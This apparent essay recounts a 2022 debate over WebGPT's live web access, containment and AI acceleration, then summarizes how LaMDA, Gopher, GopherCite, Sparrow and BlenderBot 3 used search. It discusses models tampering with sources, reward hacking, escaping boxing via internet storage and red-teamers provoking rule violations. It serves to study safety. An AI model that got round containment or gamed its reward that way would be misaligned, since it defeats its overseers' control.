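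He compared the problem to trusting someone who is holding a knife. He argued that developers should build an AI that would not stab them when they turned their backs, and that if they can't, they should not build it at all. He granted that extra protection is worth having, but he likened a rule against web access to requiring that all the knives be plastic, which would give a little protection and might make it harder to find out which systems would stab somebody.

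This argument is strong if access replaces intelligence, so that a company with a connected model feels less need to train a more capable one. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence that companies behave that way. A company can also connect its model to the web and still train a stronger one the following year, and then the access adds to the risk instead of replacing part of it. Another commenter questioned the choice between access and intelligence because intelligence is not a single quantity. Developers might prefer a model that is excellent at its task but lacks much of the other knowledge that would help it cause trouble, and limiting its access is one way to keep it from gaining that knowledge.

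Habryka's description of the project was only partly right. The WebGPT model behind the headline results used no reinforcement learning, although the team did train other versions that way on the live web. Christiano pointed out that even those versions were scored on how people judged their answers and browsing, not on distant effects on the internet. Scoring only the answer gives a model less incentive to change the world. But in the Wikipedia example, the model learns to tamper with its sources even though its score depends only on its answer. WebGPT could not do this because it had no access to web forms.

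Christiano also gave the best available account of how the decision to go ahead was made. In informal discussions about the risk, he had told members of the team that he thought the case that the project was risky was very weak. He believed the project probably would not have happened if there had been convincing arguments that it was harmful. When asked to be more precise, he said that he couldn't remember which conversations came before the work and which came after, and that he knew about OpenAI's decisions only indirectly. He thought the team on this project was unusually open to objections, partly because of Hilton, and feared that OpenAI would take risks in other cases despite good arguments against them.

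If he was right, people at OpenAI considered safety before or during the project, and a strong objection could have stopped it. But in those conversations critics had to show that the access was dangerous, whereas the principle in the paper would require the developers to show that it was safe.

### What precedent the project set

Both men thought it useful to discover bad behaviour early, but they disagreed about what other people would learn from the attempt. Habryka could accept research like WebGPT if it came with strong safeguards and a clear message that such work should soon stop, but he didn't think OpenAI had sent that message. He also rejected Hilton's argument about the drawbacks of restricting access. He wrote that if a capable model can do great harm with very little access, that is a reason to restrict access severely, and a laboratory that wants to lead on safety should be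 willing to accept the drawbacks. As far as he knew, almost nobody else was training models so directly on the internet, so giving it up would have done little to hold back the field.

Christiano thought the norm itself might do harm. If people came to regard offline models as safe, they would let models become more intelligent before they started to worry. He would rather have had a successor to WebGPT get caught reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way its developers did not intend. He expected the direct damage to be close to zero and thought researchers would learn more from a real example than from a warning. He said the argument that small failures should not be tolerated because people might get used to them is sometimes right but often wrong.

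The paper supports each of them to some extent. Nakano and colleagues stated publicly that web access should become harder to justify as models improve, which is more of a message than Habryka gave them credit for. But they put it in one paragraph near the end of a paper otherwise about how well browsing worked, and a laboratory could easily copy the method without adopting the principle.

### Whether containment could buy time

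Habryka answered Hilton's challenge about the sandbox period by arguing that much of the field was already counting on one. As he understood them, many alignment plans involved limiting what not fully trustworthy AI systems could access and using those systems for further alignment research. Some also relied on resetting the systems regularly or denying them long-term memory. He argued that a model with direct internet access could store information elsewhere, which would make such limits nearly impossible to enforce.

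As evidence, Habryka quoted a 2022 post in which OpenAI described its plan to use AI for alignment research and wrote that language models "don't need unrestricted access to the internet" for that work. He took this as a plan to keep the models safe by limiting their influence on the world. Another participant, who could think of hardly anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic interested in extensive boxing, suggested instead that the idea was to keep a system offline during training to help it turn out well aligned, and that it could be given access afterwards.

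The remark can be read either way. The word "unrestricted" also means it may not apply to a restricted browser like WebGPT's. If the second reading is right, OpenAI was recommending the opposite order from the one it had used in WebGPT's reinforcement-learning experiments, where the model had access to the live web while its weights were still changing.

Christiano denied that the best plans depended on containing the AI. A system that does useful alignment research needs access to a laboratory's own code and helps improve other models, and he thought this would give it far better opportunities to cause trouble than a web browser would. Restrictions tight enough to remove those opportunities would make the system less useful, so the laboratory would need a more intelligent one to do the same work. He expected other AI systems, rather than containment, to be the main obstacle to an AI uprising.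 He allowed that some forms of containment made more sense than others, especially detailed precautions in how a model is trained, and that a good argument about web access might change his mind.

The disagreement is partly about how long models would spend between being harmless and being uncontainable. A ban on web access would achieve almost nothing if that period is short, but could help a good deal if it lasts years, even if everyone agrees that containment will eventually fail. Neither of them offered a way to measure this in 2022, and WebGPT was too weak to provide any evidence.

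### Whether WebGPT sped up the field

The exchange became heated largely over whether WebGPT had brought dangerous AI closer, a question that had little to do with what the model might do on the web. Habryka considered WebGPT among the research that had most shortened the time until dangerous AI, because it could make language models far more profitable and push the field towards systems that act on their own. He guessed that the average OpenAI researcher shortened that time about ten times as efficiently as researchers at comparable companies such as DeepMind.

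Christiano did not think WebGPT accounted for much of the acceleration. He attributed almost all of it to products that bring in money and publicity, and to training larger models. He still criticized OpenAI in a separate comment under Hilton's post, writing that the company had sped up AI development and that this was a "significant cost that the organization did not adequately consider".

Christiano and Habryka tried to put numbers on the risk, though neither based his figure on a calculation that others could check. Christiano said he would see the matter very differently if WebGPT accounted for more than 0.1% of the risk from OpenAI's activities. Habryka thought 1% was a more reasonable starting point, since he estimated that the project used 4 to 5% of the company's research staff. The tenfold gap arose partly because Christiano was counting only the direct danger from the model. He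 said that if indirect effects were included, such as helping OpenAI to raise money, he would move back towards the project's share of the company's work.

Another commenter pointed out that Facebook had connected a chatbot to a search engine months earlier, in the work behind BlenderBot 2, and that the WebGPT paper did not cite it. If OpenAI was following others, its project had probably made less difference than Habryka feared. Someone else replied that Facebook's chatbot seemed to have much narrower access, since it received documents from a search and could not click on links. Facebook's earlier work is therefore good evidence that search would have spread without WebGPT, but weaker evidence that browsing would have. Christiano thought acceleration was the best argument against the project. He could imagine being persuaded that publishing WebGPT had done more harm than good, because it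 was an impressive use of a language model and might make other people want to try it.

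## LaMDA, January 2022: a dialogue model with a set of tools

A month after OpenAI published WebGPT, Google described a chatbot that drafted a reply, looked things up and corrected the draft before anyone saw it. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) presented a family of dialogue models, the largest with 137 billion weights. Google had trained them on 1.56 trillion words, half from dialogue on public forums and the rest from Wikipedia, programming sites and other web pages. After further training, the same model could draft replies, rate its own drafts and write search queries.

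### The toolset

The toolset consisted of a calculator, a translator and an information retrieval system. The model sent the toolset one line of text and got back a list of results.

| Text sent | Tool that answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 135+7721 | Calculator | 7856 |
| hello in French | Translator | Bonjour |
| How old is Rafael Nadal? | Information retrieval | Rafael Nadal / Age / 35 |

The toolset ran each line through all three tools and joined the results, so the model didn't have to choose a tool. A tool that couldn't interpret the line returned nothing. The retrieval system could return snippets of text from the open web with their URLs, as well as short facts such as the tennis player's age.

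### From draft to reply

LaMDA first generated a draft using only its weights, in what Thoppilan and colleagues call the "base" phase. In the "research" phase, the model received the conversation and the draft, then generated a line that began with a marker for either the toolset or the user. A program ran any line for the toolset as a query and added the result to the model's input, while a line for the user became the reply. The model determined how many queries to send, up to a limit the developers set to prevent an endless loop.

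In the paper's main example, which allowed up to four queries, one of the authors asked LaMDA what it thought of the Australian artist Rosalie Gascoigne's sculptures.

1. The base phase drafted a reply that praised Gascoigne's work, preferred her later pieces and added that she had helped inspire the painter Joan Miró. That last claim was a hallucination. Thoppilan and colleagues point out that Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s, while Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions were in the early 1970s.
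2. The research phase sent the query "Miró and Gascoigne". The toolset returned a snippet from the National Gallery of Australia's website about Gascoigne starting her career late in life.
3. The model sent exactly the same query again, which brought up the second-ranked snippet. This one came from the same page and mentioned that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement before she took up sculpture.
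4. The model then addressed the user. The final reply kept the enthusiastic tone but replaced the claim about Miró with the fact about flower arrangement, and gave the page's address.

Neither snippet contradicted the claim about Miró, but according to Thoppilan and colleagues, the model replaced it because the results contained no evidence for it. This is sensible, although it would also remove a true claim if the search missed the right page. The model also dropped the draft's opinion about the later sculptures, so it rewrote the draft rather than just correcting it.

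BlenderBot 2 searched before it wrote a reply. Thoppilan and colleagues preferred to have LaMDA search afterwards because this let them train for groundedness without losing earlier gains in safety and quality. Their results support this. When they added the research phase to the largest model, its safety score rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.2%, and the share of sensible replies hardly changed.

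### How crowdworkers' searches became training data

LaMDA learned to do research by copying crowdworkers. They chatted with the model or read earlier conversations, and decided whether each of its statements needed checking. They skipped common knowledge and remarks about the character LaMDA was playing, such as "I baked three cakes last week".

When a claim needed checking, the worker typed queries into the same toolset the model would later use. The worker could then rewrite the statement to fit the results and add the address of any web page that supported it.

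From these corrections, the model learned to write the worker's query, given the conversation and the faulty draft. It also learned to respond to the result with either another query or a corrected reply. In one example, the draft gives Nadal's age as 31, the toolset returns 35, and the corrected reply gives 35. The workers produced about 4,000 conversations with 40,000 turns this way. They also labelled the model's own queries and revisions as correct or incorrect in 9,000 turns.

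### Groundedness results

Thoppilan and colleagues counted groundedness by reply, and used a companion measure called informativeness:

groundedness = replies with supported claims / replies with claims about the world

informativeness = replies with supported claims / all replies

A reply such as "That's a great idea" makes no claim about the world, so it lowers informativeness but does not affect groundedness. Crowdworkers judged the models' replies at 784 points in conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia, an earlier dataset. The last column of this table follows from the two published measures.

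| Model | Groundedness | Informativeness | Unsupported claims, as a share of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion weights, no fine-tuning | 45.0% | 29.2% | 35.7% |
| 8 billion, no fine-tuning | 47.1% | 29.5% | 33.1% |
| 137 billion, no fine-tuning | 57.9% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| 137 billion, quality and safety training only | 67.9% | 50.5% | 23.9% |
| 2 billion, all training including search | 53.0% | 41.8% | 37.1% |
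| 8 billion, all training including search | 64.6% | 50.2% | 27.5% |
| 137 billion, all training including search | 73.2% | 62.3% | 22.8% |

Fine-tuning raised groundedness at every size, and the fully fine-tuned model with 8 billion weights beat the untuned model with 137 billion. Search accounts for only part of the gain. In the largest model, quality and safety training raised groundedness by 10 points before the model had learned to use the toolset. Learning to search added another 5.3 points. If the two versions were equally grounded, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in 25.

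The first 10 points may have come from the instructions for rating quality. Crowdworkers had to mark a reply as not making sense if it seemed factually wrong, so training the model to be sensible probably also taught it to avoid some false statements.

Search also led the largest LaMDA model to make claims about the world more often, in about 85% of its replies compared with 74% after quality and safety training alone. The share of all replies with unsupported claims fell by only about one percentage point, so search mostly added supported claims rather than removing unsupported ones.

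Citation accuracy was 65% for the largest model, and Thoppilan and colleagues give no figure for the other sizes or for versions without search. They define the measure as the share of replies that include a source's address when they need one, so a reply can count as accurate even if it misreports the page.

Crowdworkers who used the toolset to write replies scored much higher than LaMDA on groundedness and informativeness. Workers without the toolset scored below LaMDA on informativeness. The human scores appear only in charts. Thoppilan and colleagues warn that the workers had little training and no incentive to write good replies, so their scores may be a weak standard. However, Cheng and Thoppilan (2022), in a Google blog post also titled *LaMDA*, describe the groundedness test as especially difficult.

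The published conversations show some of the errors LaMDA still made. It correctly told a user that Yuri Gagarin had never landed on the Moon, then said a few turns later that he had brought back Moon rocks. When asked how many of 184,624 apples would be left after giving away 18,371, it answered 164,292 instead of 166,253. When the user reworded the question slightly, it answered six and cited a homework site. The calculator could have done the subtraction, but only if the model had sent it the numbers in a readable form.

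### How far LaMDA was connected to the web

LaMDA had narrower read access than WebGPT because it had no command for opening a page or following a link. It received only brief snippets, whereas BlenderBot 2 received the opening text of several pages. None of LaMDA's tools gave it write access.

Thoppilan and colleagues don't name the retrieval system, and they don't say how many pages it covered or whether its index was live. Google very likely used a version of its own search engine, but they don't confirm this.

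LaMDA gave a price for Ford shares that was correct at the time of the conversation. It also gave the temperature in San Francisco and the exchange rate between the dollar and the Norwegian krone. These answers suggest that at least part of the system used live data. They don't show how recent the web pages were, because search engines can get prices and weather from separate data feeds. The groundedness test doesn't show this either, because conversations on encyclopedia topics seldom depend on recent news.

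LaMDA learned to use the toolset from saved examples of searches, and the paper describes no reinforcement learning. Its training therefore did not pose the danger that Nakano and colleagues saw in training on the live web.

### What the paper counted as safety

Google's researchers wrote a list of rules that LaMDA's replies should never break, drawing on the company's published AI principles. The rules fall into three groups:

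- **Harm.** The model should avoid violent or sexually explicit content, instructions for dangerous activities, medical and financial advice, and personal information that could help someone commit fraud.
- **Unjust treatment.** It should avoid slurs, stereotypes and content that may incite hatred.
- **Misinformation and divisive opinions.** It should avoid conspiracy theories, claims that contradict expert consensus, and taking sides on political parties or candidates.

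To teach the model these rules, people held about 8,000 conversations with it, in some of which they deliberately tried to provoke unsafe replies. Crowdworkers labelled about 48,000 of the replies, and the model learned to predict their labels. In use, it wrote several candidate replies and discarded any whose predicted safety fell below a set level. It then ranked the others by predicted quality:

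score = 3 × p(sensible) + p(specific) + p(interesting)

Suppose one candidate has probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another has 0.7, 0.9 and 0.2. The first scores 3.3 and the second 3.2, so the model sends the first, even though the second is more specific and more interesting.

On a test of provocative messages, the largest model's share of safe replies rose from 88.0% before fine-tuning to 95.2% after all its fine-tuning. Size alone made little difference, since the smallest model scored 84.8% before fine-tuning.

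The rules all concern what the user reads. None of them covers access to tools, and Thoppilan and colleagues describe no similar filter for the queries the model sends or the snippets it receives. The rules still affect how the model uses what it finds. After giving a user Ford's share price, LaMDA refused to say whether to buy the shares, even when the user pressed it repeatedly.

The omission is defensible for these tools, because a calculator, a translator and a retrieval system that returns text give a model no obvious way to change anything in the outside world. But the same loop would work with other tools. Thoppilan and colleagues compare their method to an earlier system that calls outside software during conversations about movie tickets. If a tool could complete a purchase, the purchase would go through before any filter checked the reply. The LaMDA paper cites the WebGPT paper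 but does not discuss that paper's proposal about the burden of proof.

### Google's limits on public access

Google opened LaMDA to its own staff first. In May 2022 its chief executive, Pichai (2022), said at the company's developer conference that testing by thousands of employees had reduced inaccurate and offensive replies. He also introduced LaMDA 2 and an app, AI Test Kitchen, that would eventually let people outside Google try the model. BigDATAwire reported that the app was then available only inside the company.

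Google began the public rollout on 25 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022). People had to request access, and Google admitted them in small groups. Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot* reported that they had to be in the United States and use an Android phone, though an iPhone version was due within weeks. The headline refers to a widely publicized claim that LaMDA was sentient. Google extended the app to Australia and New Zealand in October.

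Users could try LaMDA only through three demonstrations. In "Imagine It", they named a place and the model described it. "List It" broke a goal into smaller tasks. "Talk About It (Dogs Edition)" allowed open-ended conversation about dogs, and the model tried to steer users back if they changed the subject.

Chung (2022), the head of Google Research Australia, explained these limits most fully in *Aussies, join us in the AI Test Kitchen*. She wrote that product experts had tried to make LaMDA misbehave and had found further harmful outputs, some subtle. The model could stereotype people by gender or cultural background, and it sometimes failed to reply to harmless messages because it had difficulty telling them from hostile ones. Google had added techniques for keeping conversations on topic and filters for prohibited words and phrases. Chung wrote that these measures had "minimised the risk,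 but not eliminated it".

Users could also rate a reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue, and Google planned to use the ratings to develop future products. This was a slower and more controlled way of learning from users than Microsoft had advertised for Tay.

Chung and Pichai justified the gradual release by pointing to what LaMDA might say to people. Neither mentioned that it could search, and Google did not say in its descriptions of the three demonstrations whether the toolset was switched on. Pichai promised to open access "over the coming months" while consulting AI researchers, social scientists and human rights experts, but he did not name a test that LaMDA would have to pass first.

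## DeepMind's search-using models, 2022

WebGPT and LaMDA learned to search from thousands of human examples. In March 2022, researchers at DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, showed that a language model could use search results with no extra training. Another DeepMind paper that month introduced GopherCite, which supported its answers with quotations from web pages. In September, DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot that chose when to rely on a search. All three systems used Google, but only Sparrow wrote its own queries.

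### Search results in the prompt

The first system used Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights and training text that ended in November 2020. In *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering*, Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2022) adapted Gopher's input text without changing its weights. They used few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples in a model's input so that it continues the pattern.

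1. A program sent the question to Google word for word and downloaded the top 20 pages.
2. It cut the pages, which averaged about 2,000 words, into paragraphs of six sentences. It ranked these by the words they shared with the question, giving rare words more weight, and kept the best 50.
3. For each paragraph, Gopher received 15 examples, each consisting of some evidence, a question and its answer, followed by the new paragraph and question. One example had a passage about the novel *Life of Pi*, asked for the tiger's name and gave the answer "Richard Parker".
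4. Gopher wrote four answers for each paragraph, or 200 in total, and the program picked the one with the highest score.

The simplest score was the probability that Gopher gave to the answer after reading the question and the paragraph. But Gopher may favour a phrase just because it appears in the paragraph. Another score turns the problem around:

score = p(question | answer, paragraph) × p(answer | paragraph) / p(question | paragraph)

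Suppose the question is how many episodes the second season of *Breaking Bad* had, and a paragraph gives both the year the season began, 2009, and the number of episodes, 13. That question is much more likely given the answer "13" than given "2009". If the probabilities were exact, this formula would always give the same result as the simple score, by Bayes' rule. A language model's estimates are not that consistent, so the formula can provide a second check on the answer.

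Combining several of these probabilities gave the best results. A smaller model with 7 billion parameters calculated the extra ones, and the team used a tenth of the data to set the weight of each.

Lazaridou and colleagues tried the method on Natural Questions and three other tests. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one page. FEVER tests whether a model can judge if evidence supports a claim. StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sloth could watch a whole episode of *Scrubs* underwater, require connecting unrelated facts.

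| Test | No search | Google, simple score | Google, combined score | Evidence supplied by the test's makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 25.8% | 32.7% | 38.4% | 61.7% |
| HotpotQA | 21.2% | 26.3% | 30.3% | 54.8% |
| FEVER | 44.5% | 52.0% | 57.2% | 66.6% |
| StrategyQA | 61.0% | 64.6% | 66.2% | 80.4% |

The first two columns of results are the fairest measure of what search added, because the version without search did not use the combined score. Much of the gain depended on reading many paragraphs. When Gopher gave only one answer, search added 1.4 percentage points on Natural Questions and 0.1 on StrategyQA.

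Sending the question to Google unchanged worked well for simple questions. The top 50 paragraphs contained the answer for 85.0% of Natural Questions, slightly better than DPR's 84% with stored Wikipedia passages, compared with 55.5% for HotpotQA. One HotpotQA question asked how a woman's mother was related to the man who was Ethiopia's emperor from 1930 to 1974, which a person would probably look up in two steps. Gopher also missed many answers even when it had the right evidence, as the last column of the table shows.

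Search helped smaller models on factual questions. With Google, the 7-billion-parameter model beat Gopher without search on both Natural Questions and HotpotQA. On Natural Questions, it needed only five retrieved paragraphs, and even a 1-billion-parameter model could beat Gopher. The paper concludes that "searching the Internet is worth more than 273 billion parameters". That holds for looking up short facts, but on FEVER and StrategyQA, models with fewer than 7 billion parameters performed at about chance level without search and gained little from it.

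Lazaridou and colleagues also tested Gopher on 80 questions about facts from 2021 or later, which it could not have seen in training. Search raised accuracy from 15.8% to 22.4%, a difference of about five questions. Accuracy was still lower than on the full set, and they suspected that Gopher's older knowledge was conflicting with the pages it was given.

Because the method did not change the model's weights, it would work with almost any language model. The team expected "a number of safety issues" from using the whole web instead of Wikipedia, including misinformation and harmful content. They relied on the search engine's safeguards and called for more work on the risks. They also warned that changes in search results would make the experiments harder to reproduce, and planned to publish the addresses of the pages they had used.

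### Questions about the week's news

University and institute researchers ran a larger test of fresh information in *RealTime QA* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022). They collected about 30 questions a week from news quizzes by CNN, USA Today and The Week. Every Saturday they posted the new questions and immediately ran several systems on them. One system gave GPT-3 the titles and opening paragraphs of five news articles from a Google search. Another gave it passages from the December 2018 copy of Wikipedia that DPR used.

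These are the results for GPT-3 on 1,470 questions, from June 2022 to June 2023:

| What GPT-3 received | Multiple choice | Exact answer without choices |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 44.9% | 15.3% |
| Passages from 2018 Wikipedia | 43.9% | 13.3% |
| Articles from Google search | 66.5% | 34.6% |

Articles from the search more than doubled GPT-3's share of exact answers, while text from the old encyclopedia slightly lowered it. The search covered only the three outlets that wrote the quizzes, which probably made the right article easier to find than on the open web. GPT-3 still did far worse than the researchers, who used Google to answer 96.7% of a sample of 300 multiple-choice questions correctly.

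When the search returned old articles, GPT-3 tended to give an old answer. In July 2022, it was asked which head of state had announced his resignation that week. The expected answer was Boris Johnson, although a British prime minister is not a head of state. The search returned 2021 articles about Andrew Cuomo, the governor of New York, and GPT-3 named him. When it was asked in June what the US tax agency had announced that week, it repeated a January plan to start processing tax returns.

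The prompt included the dates of the question and every article, so GPT-3 had the information needed to detect the gap. In the first six weeks, including the dates raised multiple-choice accuracy from 65.9% to 69.3% but did not change the share of exact answers. Kasai and colleagues wanted such a system to alert the user or the search component when its evidence was insufficient. Some questions about current events concern the past, such as when Microsoft launched a browser it had just retired, so they did not restrict the search to recent articles.

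They also sorted GPT-3's exact answers from those six weeks by hand. Of these, 52% were right, 34% were wrong because of poor search results, and 13% were wrong because of misreading. Accuracy also fell considerably when the search was run more than about a day after the questions appeared, because "this week" in a question soon referred to the wrong week. The problem persists in newer systems. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) instructs models to check the publication date of every page they visit.

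### GopherCite: answers with quotations

LaMDA supported a claim with a web address, so users had to find the relevant passage themselves. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) introduced GopherCite, a version of Gopher trained to give an answer with a page's title and an exact quotation from that page. As in the few-shot system, a program sent the user's question to Google unchanged, but GopherCite could read much longer extracts, up to about 4,000 tokens at a time.

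The team used few-shot prompting to make Gopher produce tens of thousands of candidate answers, rather than paying people to write examples. Contractors picked out the good ones, and about 5,000 of these served as the first training examples. After a short period of fine-tuning, the model quoted its source perfectly about 75% of the time. The software could prevent the remaining errors by restricting quotations to text that appeared in the retrieved pages, though a genuine quotation might still not support the answer.

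Human contractors compared pairs of GopherCite's answers and chose the one they preferred. They also marked whether each answer was plausible (a reasonable reply to the question) and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. An answer could pass only one of these tests. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that strawberries are the only fruit with seeds on the outside. The quotation supported this claim, but the claim did not answer the question.

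The team trained a reward model on 33,242 of these pairs and used it for reinforcement learning and for choosing the best of several answers. As with WebGPT, this training could not penalize selective quotation, because neither the contractors nor the reward model saw the rest of the page.

The best version gave plausible and supported answers to 80% of the questions from Natural Questions and 67% of those from ELI5, the Reddit collection that WebGPT also used. The reference answers and Wikipedia paragraphs supplied with Natural Questions scored 83.5%. The tests had only 115 and 121 questions, so the margin of error is six or seven points either way.

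Choosing the best of 64 answers raised the fine-tuned model's pass rate on Natural Questions from 50.4% with its first answer to 80.0%. Adding reinforcement learning lowered the best-of-64 rate to 74.8%, perhaps because it made the answers less varied, an explanation Nakano and colleagues had also suggested for WebGPT. But reinforcement learning helped on ELI5, where the best version combined it with choosing among 16 answers.

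### Declining to answer

GopherCite could also decline to answer, replying "I don't know" when the reward model's score for its best answer was below a set threshold. Developers could raise the threshold to make it decline more often. When it attempted 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its answers to Natural Questions and more than 80% of its answers to ELI5 were plausible and supported.

If those rates were exactly 90% and 80%, the outcome for every 100 questions would be:

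| Setting | Good answers | Poor answers | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, all attempted | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Natural Questions, 70% attempted | 63 | 7 | 30 |
| ELI5, all attempted | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| ELI5, 70% attempted | 56 | 14 | 30 |

On Natural Questions, declining to answer would remove 13 poor answers but also 17 good ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does much more harm than no answer, as it might with a medical question, but not for a trivia question.

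### Supported answers that were false

Contractors could rate an answer plausible and supported even if it was false. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, people rated 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.4% true. Gopher without search scored 31.0% for truth, though it also gave more uninformative answers. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. It also answered that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, citing a page about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

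Menick and colleagues attributed part of this to the requirement for a quotation. Few pages state that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so GopherCite had little to quote in support of a true answer. It did better on the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains, because articles debunking it are easy to find.

GopherCite accepted whatever Google returned, including unreliable sites. The team argued that an approved list of sources would not solve this, because even Wikipedia has errors and no list could cover every subject. Like OpenAI, they warned of cherry-picked evidence and suggested debate as a remedy. They added that a quotation could present one side of a dispute as fact.

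### How Sparrow searched

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) extended this work to conversation in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. Their chatbot, Sparrow, used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Sparrow continues a written transcript in which each turn starts with a label for the speaker. The team added two more labels, one for search queries and one for search results.

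If a user in London asks about the weather, for example, the model can write a turn labelled as a query, such as "weather in london today". A program sends that text to Google and adds an extract of up to 500 characters from one of the results as the next turn. The model reads the extract before writing its reply, and the user can also see the extract.

In a simple version, the program compared the probabilities of the query label and Sparrow's own label, and continued with the more likely one. The best version used more computing power:

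1. The model wrote four replies without searching.
2. It also wrote two queries, and the program fetched two results for each.
3. The model wrote one reply from each of the four results.
4. Two reward models scored all eight replies, and the user received the winner.

This version therefore ran a search before determining whether one was needed, then chose whether to use the results. About 90% of the time, its choice matched people's judgement of whether a reply needed evidence.

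### Rules and the rule-violation model

Sparrow had 23 rules, including "Do not offer financial advice" and a ban on threatening statements. LaMDA's researchers had also written rules, but they trained their model on broader safety labels. Glaese and colleagues asked raters about each rule separately, because people agree more often about a specific rule than about harm in general. Agreement between raters was 0.53 with specific rules and 0.37 with a single rule against harmful statements, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

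To collect examples, the team gave each participant one rule and asked them to talk Sparrow into breaking it. The participant then judged whether it had. From these judgements, a rule-violation model learned to read a conversation and a rule and estimate the probability that Sparrow had broken it. A separate preference model predicted which replies people would like. The program combined the two when it chose among the eight replies:

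score = 1 / (1 + exp(average preference − preference)) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Each p is the probability that the reply follows one of the n rules. Suppose there are two rules. Reply A has a preference score one point above average, which gives 0.73 for the first part. Its probabilities of following the rules are 0.9 and 0.4, and their geometric mean is 0.6, so A scores 0.73 × 0.6 = 0.44. Reply B has an average preference score, which gives 0.5, and a 0.95 probability of following each rule. It scores 0.48, so it ranks higher.

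Breaking a single rule lowers a reply's score less when the formula covers more rules. With all 23 rules included, a reply that is 99% likely to break one and certain to follow the rest loses only about 18% of its score. If it had reply A's preference score, it would get 0.60, which is higher than the score of an average reply that breaks no rules. The preference model would not necessarily give such a reply a low score, because many of the people who supplied its training data had never worked with the rules.

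Reinforcement learning also rewarded Sparrow for giving responses people liked and for following the rules. During this training, Sparrow continued existing conversations, writing the user's turns as well as its own. Some of the opening questions came from another model prompted to be hostile.

### How often Sparrow succeeded

When a question called for facts and Sparrow gave evidence, people judged 78% of its replies plausible and supported. Sparrow gave evidence in 84% of the cases where people thought it was needed, so about two-thirds of all replies in those cases had adequate support. Some of the replies without evidence were still acceptable, such as those declining to give medical advice. A version of Chinchilla that was prompted but not fine-tuned, and had to search every time, scored 61%. Using the reward models to select one of eight replies from this version raised the score to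 71%, so more than half of the improvement from 61% to 78% came without changing Chinchilla's weights.

The researchers also fact-checked 100 ordinary conversations with Sparrow and 100 with the prompted model without search. They rated 63% of Sparrow's replies entirely true, compared with 44% for the other model. Their ratings may have been biased, since they did the checking themselves and hoped for a particular result. They also stressed that people trying to catch Sparrow in an error could easily do so.

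People who tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. The training did not help with the rules on stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical and legal advice. One likely reason is that the team collected less data on these rules, to protect participants' well-being.

Search may have been another reason, because a result could give Sparrow material for a reply that its rules prohibited. Glaese and colleagues report that Sparrow often found convincing pages to support medical or financial answers, and sometimes to support stereotyped opinions. They had switched on Google's SafeSearch filter but did not block forums in general. They did not study how trustworthy Sparrow's sources were, and noted that a supported statement could still be false.

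The rules also apply to individual replies, so they can miss a pattern across many replies. Reinforcement learning made Sparrow somewhat more likely to give stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions, partly because it gave fewer "I don't know" answers.

### What the models could send out

In the few-shot system and GopherCite, a program copied the question into Google, so the model could not use the search to send out its own text. Sparrow wrote its own queries, which were the only text it could send out apart from its replies to the user. It could not choose a web address, follow a link or fill in a form. The program downloaded the pages that Google listed, so a query could indirectly cause requests to other sites, but this gave Sparrow much less control than WebGPT had when it clicked on links.

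The papers' main discussions present these narrow connections as shortcomings rather than safeguards. Lazaridou and colleagues considered using the question unchanged as the search query an adequate first step, but expected models that learned to search to do better. Menick and colleagues described the richer searching in WebGPT and LaMDA as an "exciting, complementary direction". Glaese and colleagues listed as a limitation that Sparrow used one extract at a time, while WebGPT could scroll and click on links.

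Sparrow also sent live queries to Google during reinforcement learning. Its best version depended on this training, unlike WebGPT's headline model. The training scored Sparrow's replies for both preference and rule-following, but its queries only for preference. The main text of the Sparrow paper cites WebGPT but does not discuss Nakano and colleagues' proposal about the burden of proof for web access.

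In a sample conversation in Sparrow's prompt, the chatbot says that, "for safety reasons", it is "only connected to the outside world through our conversation and google search". The prompt for the version without search, which the team had based on an earlier prompt for Gopher, gives the same reason but mentions only the conversation. The team added Google when they gave the chatbot a search engine. Sparrow's prompt with search does not explain what danger limiting the chatbot's connections was meant to prevent, or why adding Google was acceptable.

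## BlenderBot 3, August 2022: web search in a public demonstration

On 5 August 2022, Meta put BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that could search the live web, on a public website and invited adults in the United States to talk to it about almost anything. Google began letting outsiders try LaMDA later that month, but only in three narrow demonstrations. Meta planned to train later versions of BlenderBot on what the public said to it. Within days, reporters found BlenderBot 3 repeating antisemitic stereotypes and claiming that Donald Trump was still president.

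### SeeKeR

BlenderBot 3's design came from SeeKeR, a system that Meta's researchers had published in March. BlenderBot 2 passed excerpts from several pages straight to the model that wrote the reply. According to Shuster, Komeili and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models that Seek for Knowledge*, it could mix up facts from different pages, or ignore them and reply with something generic. SeeKeR adds a step in between. One model does three jobs in turn, and a marker in its input indicates which job comes next:

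1. It reads the conversation and writes a search query.
2. It reads the pages from the search engine and copies out the most relevant phrases or sentences.
3. It reads the conversation and the copied text, and writes the reply.

Crowdworkers who chatted with SeeKeR found 46.5% of its replies knowledgeable, compared with 27.9% for BlenderBot 2. They marked about 4% of each system's replies as factually incorrect.

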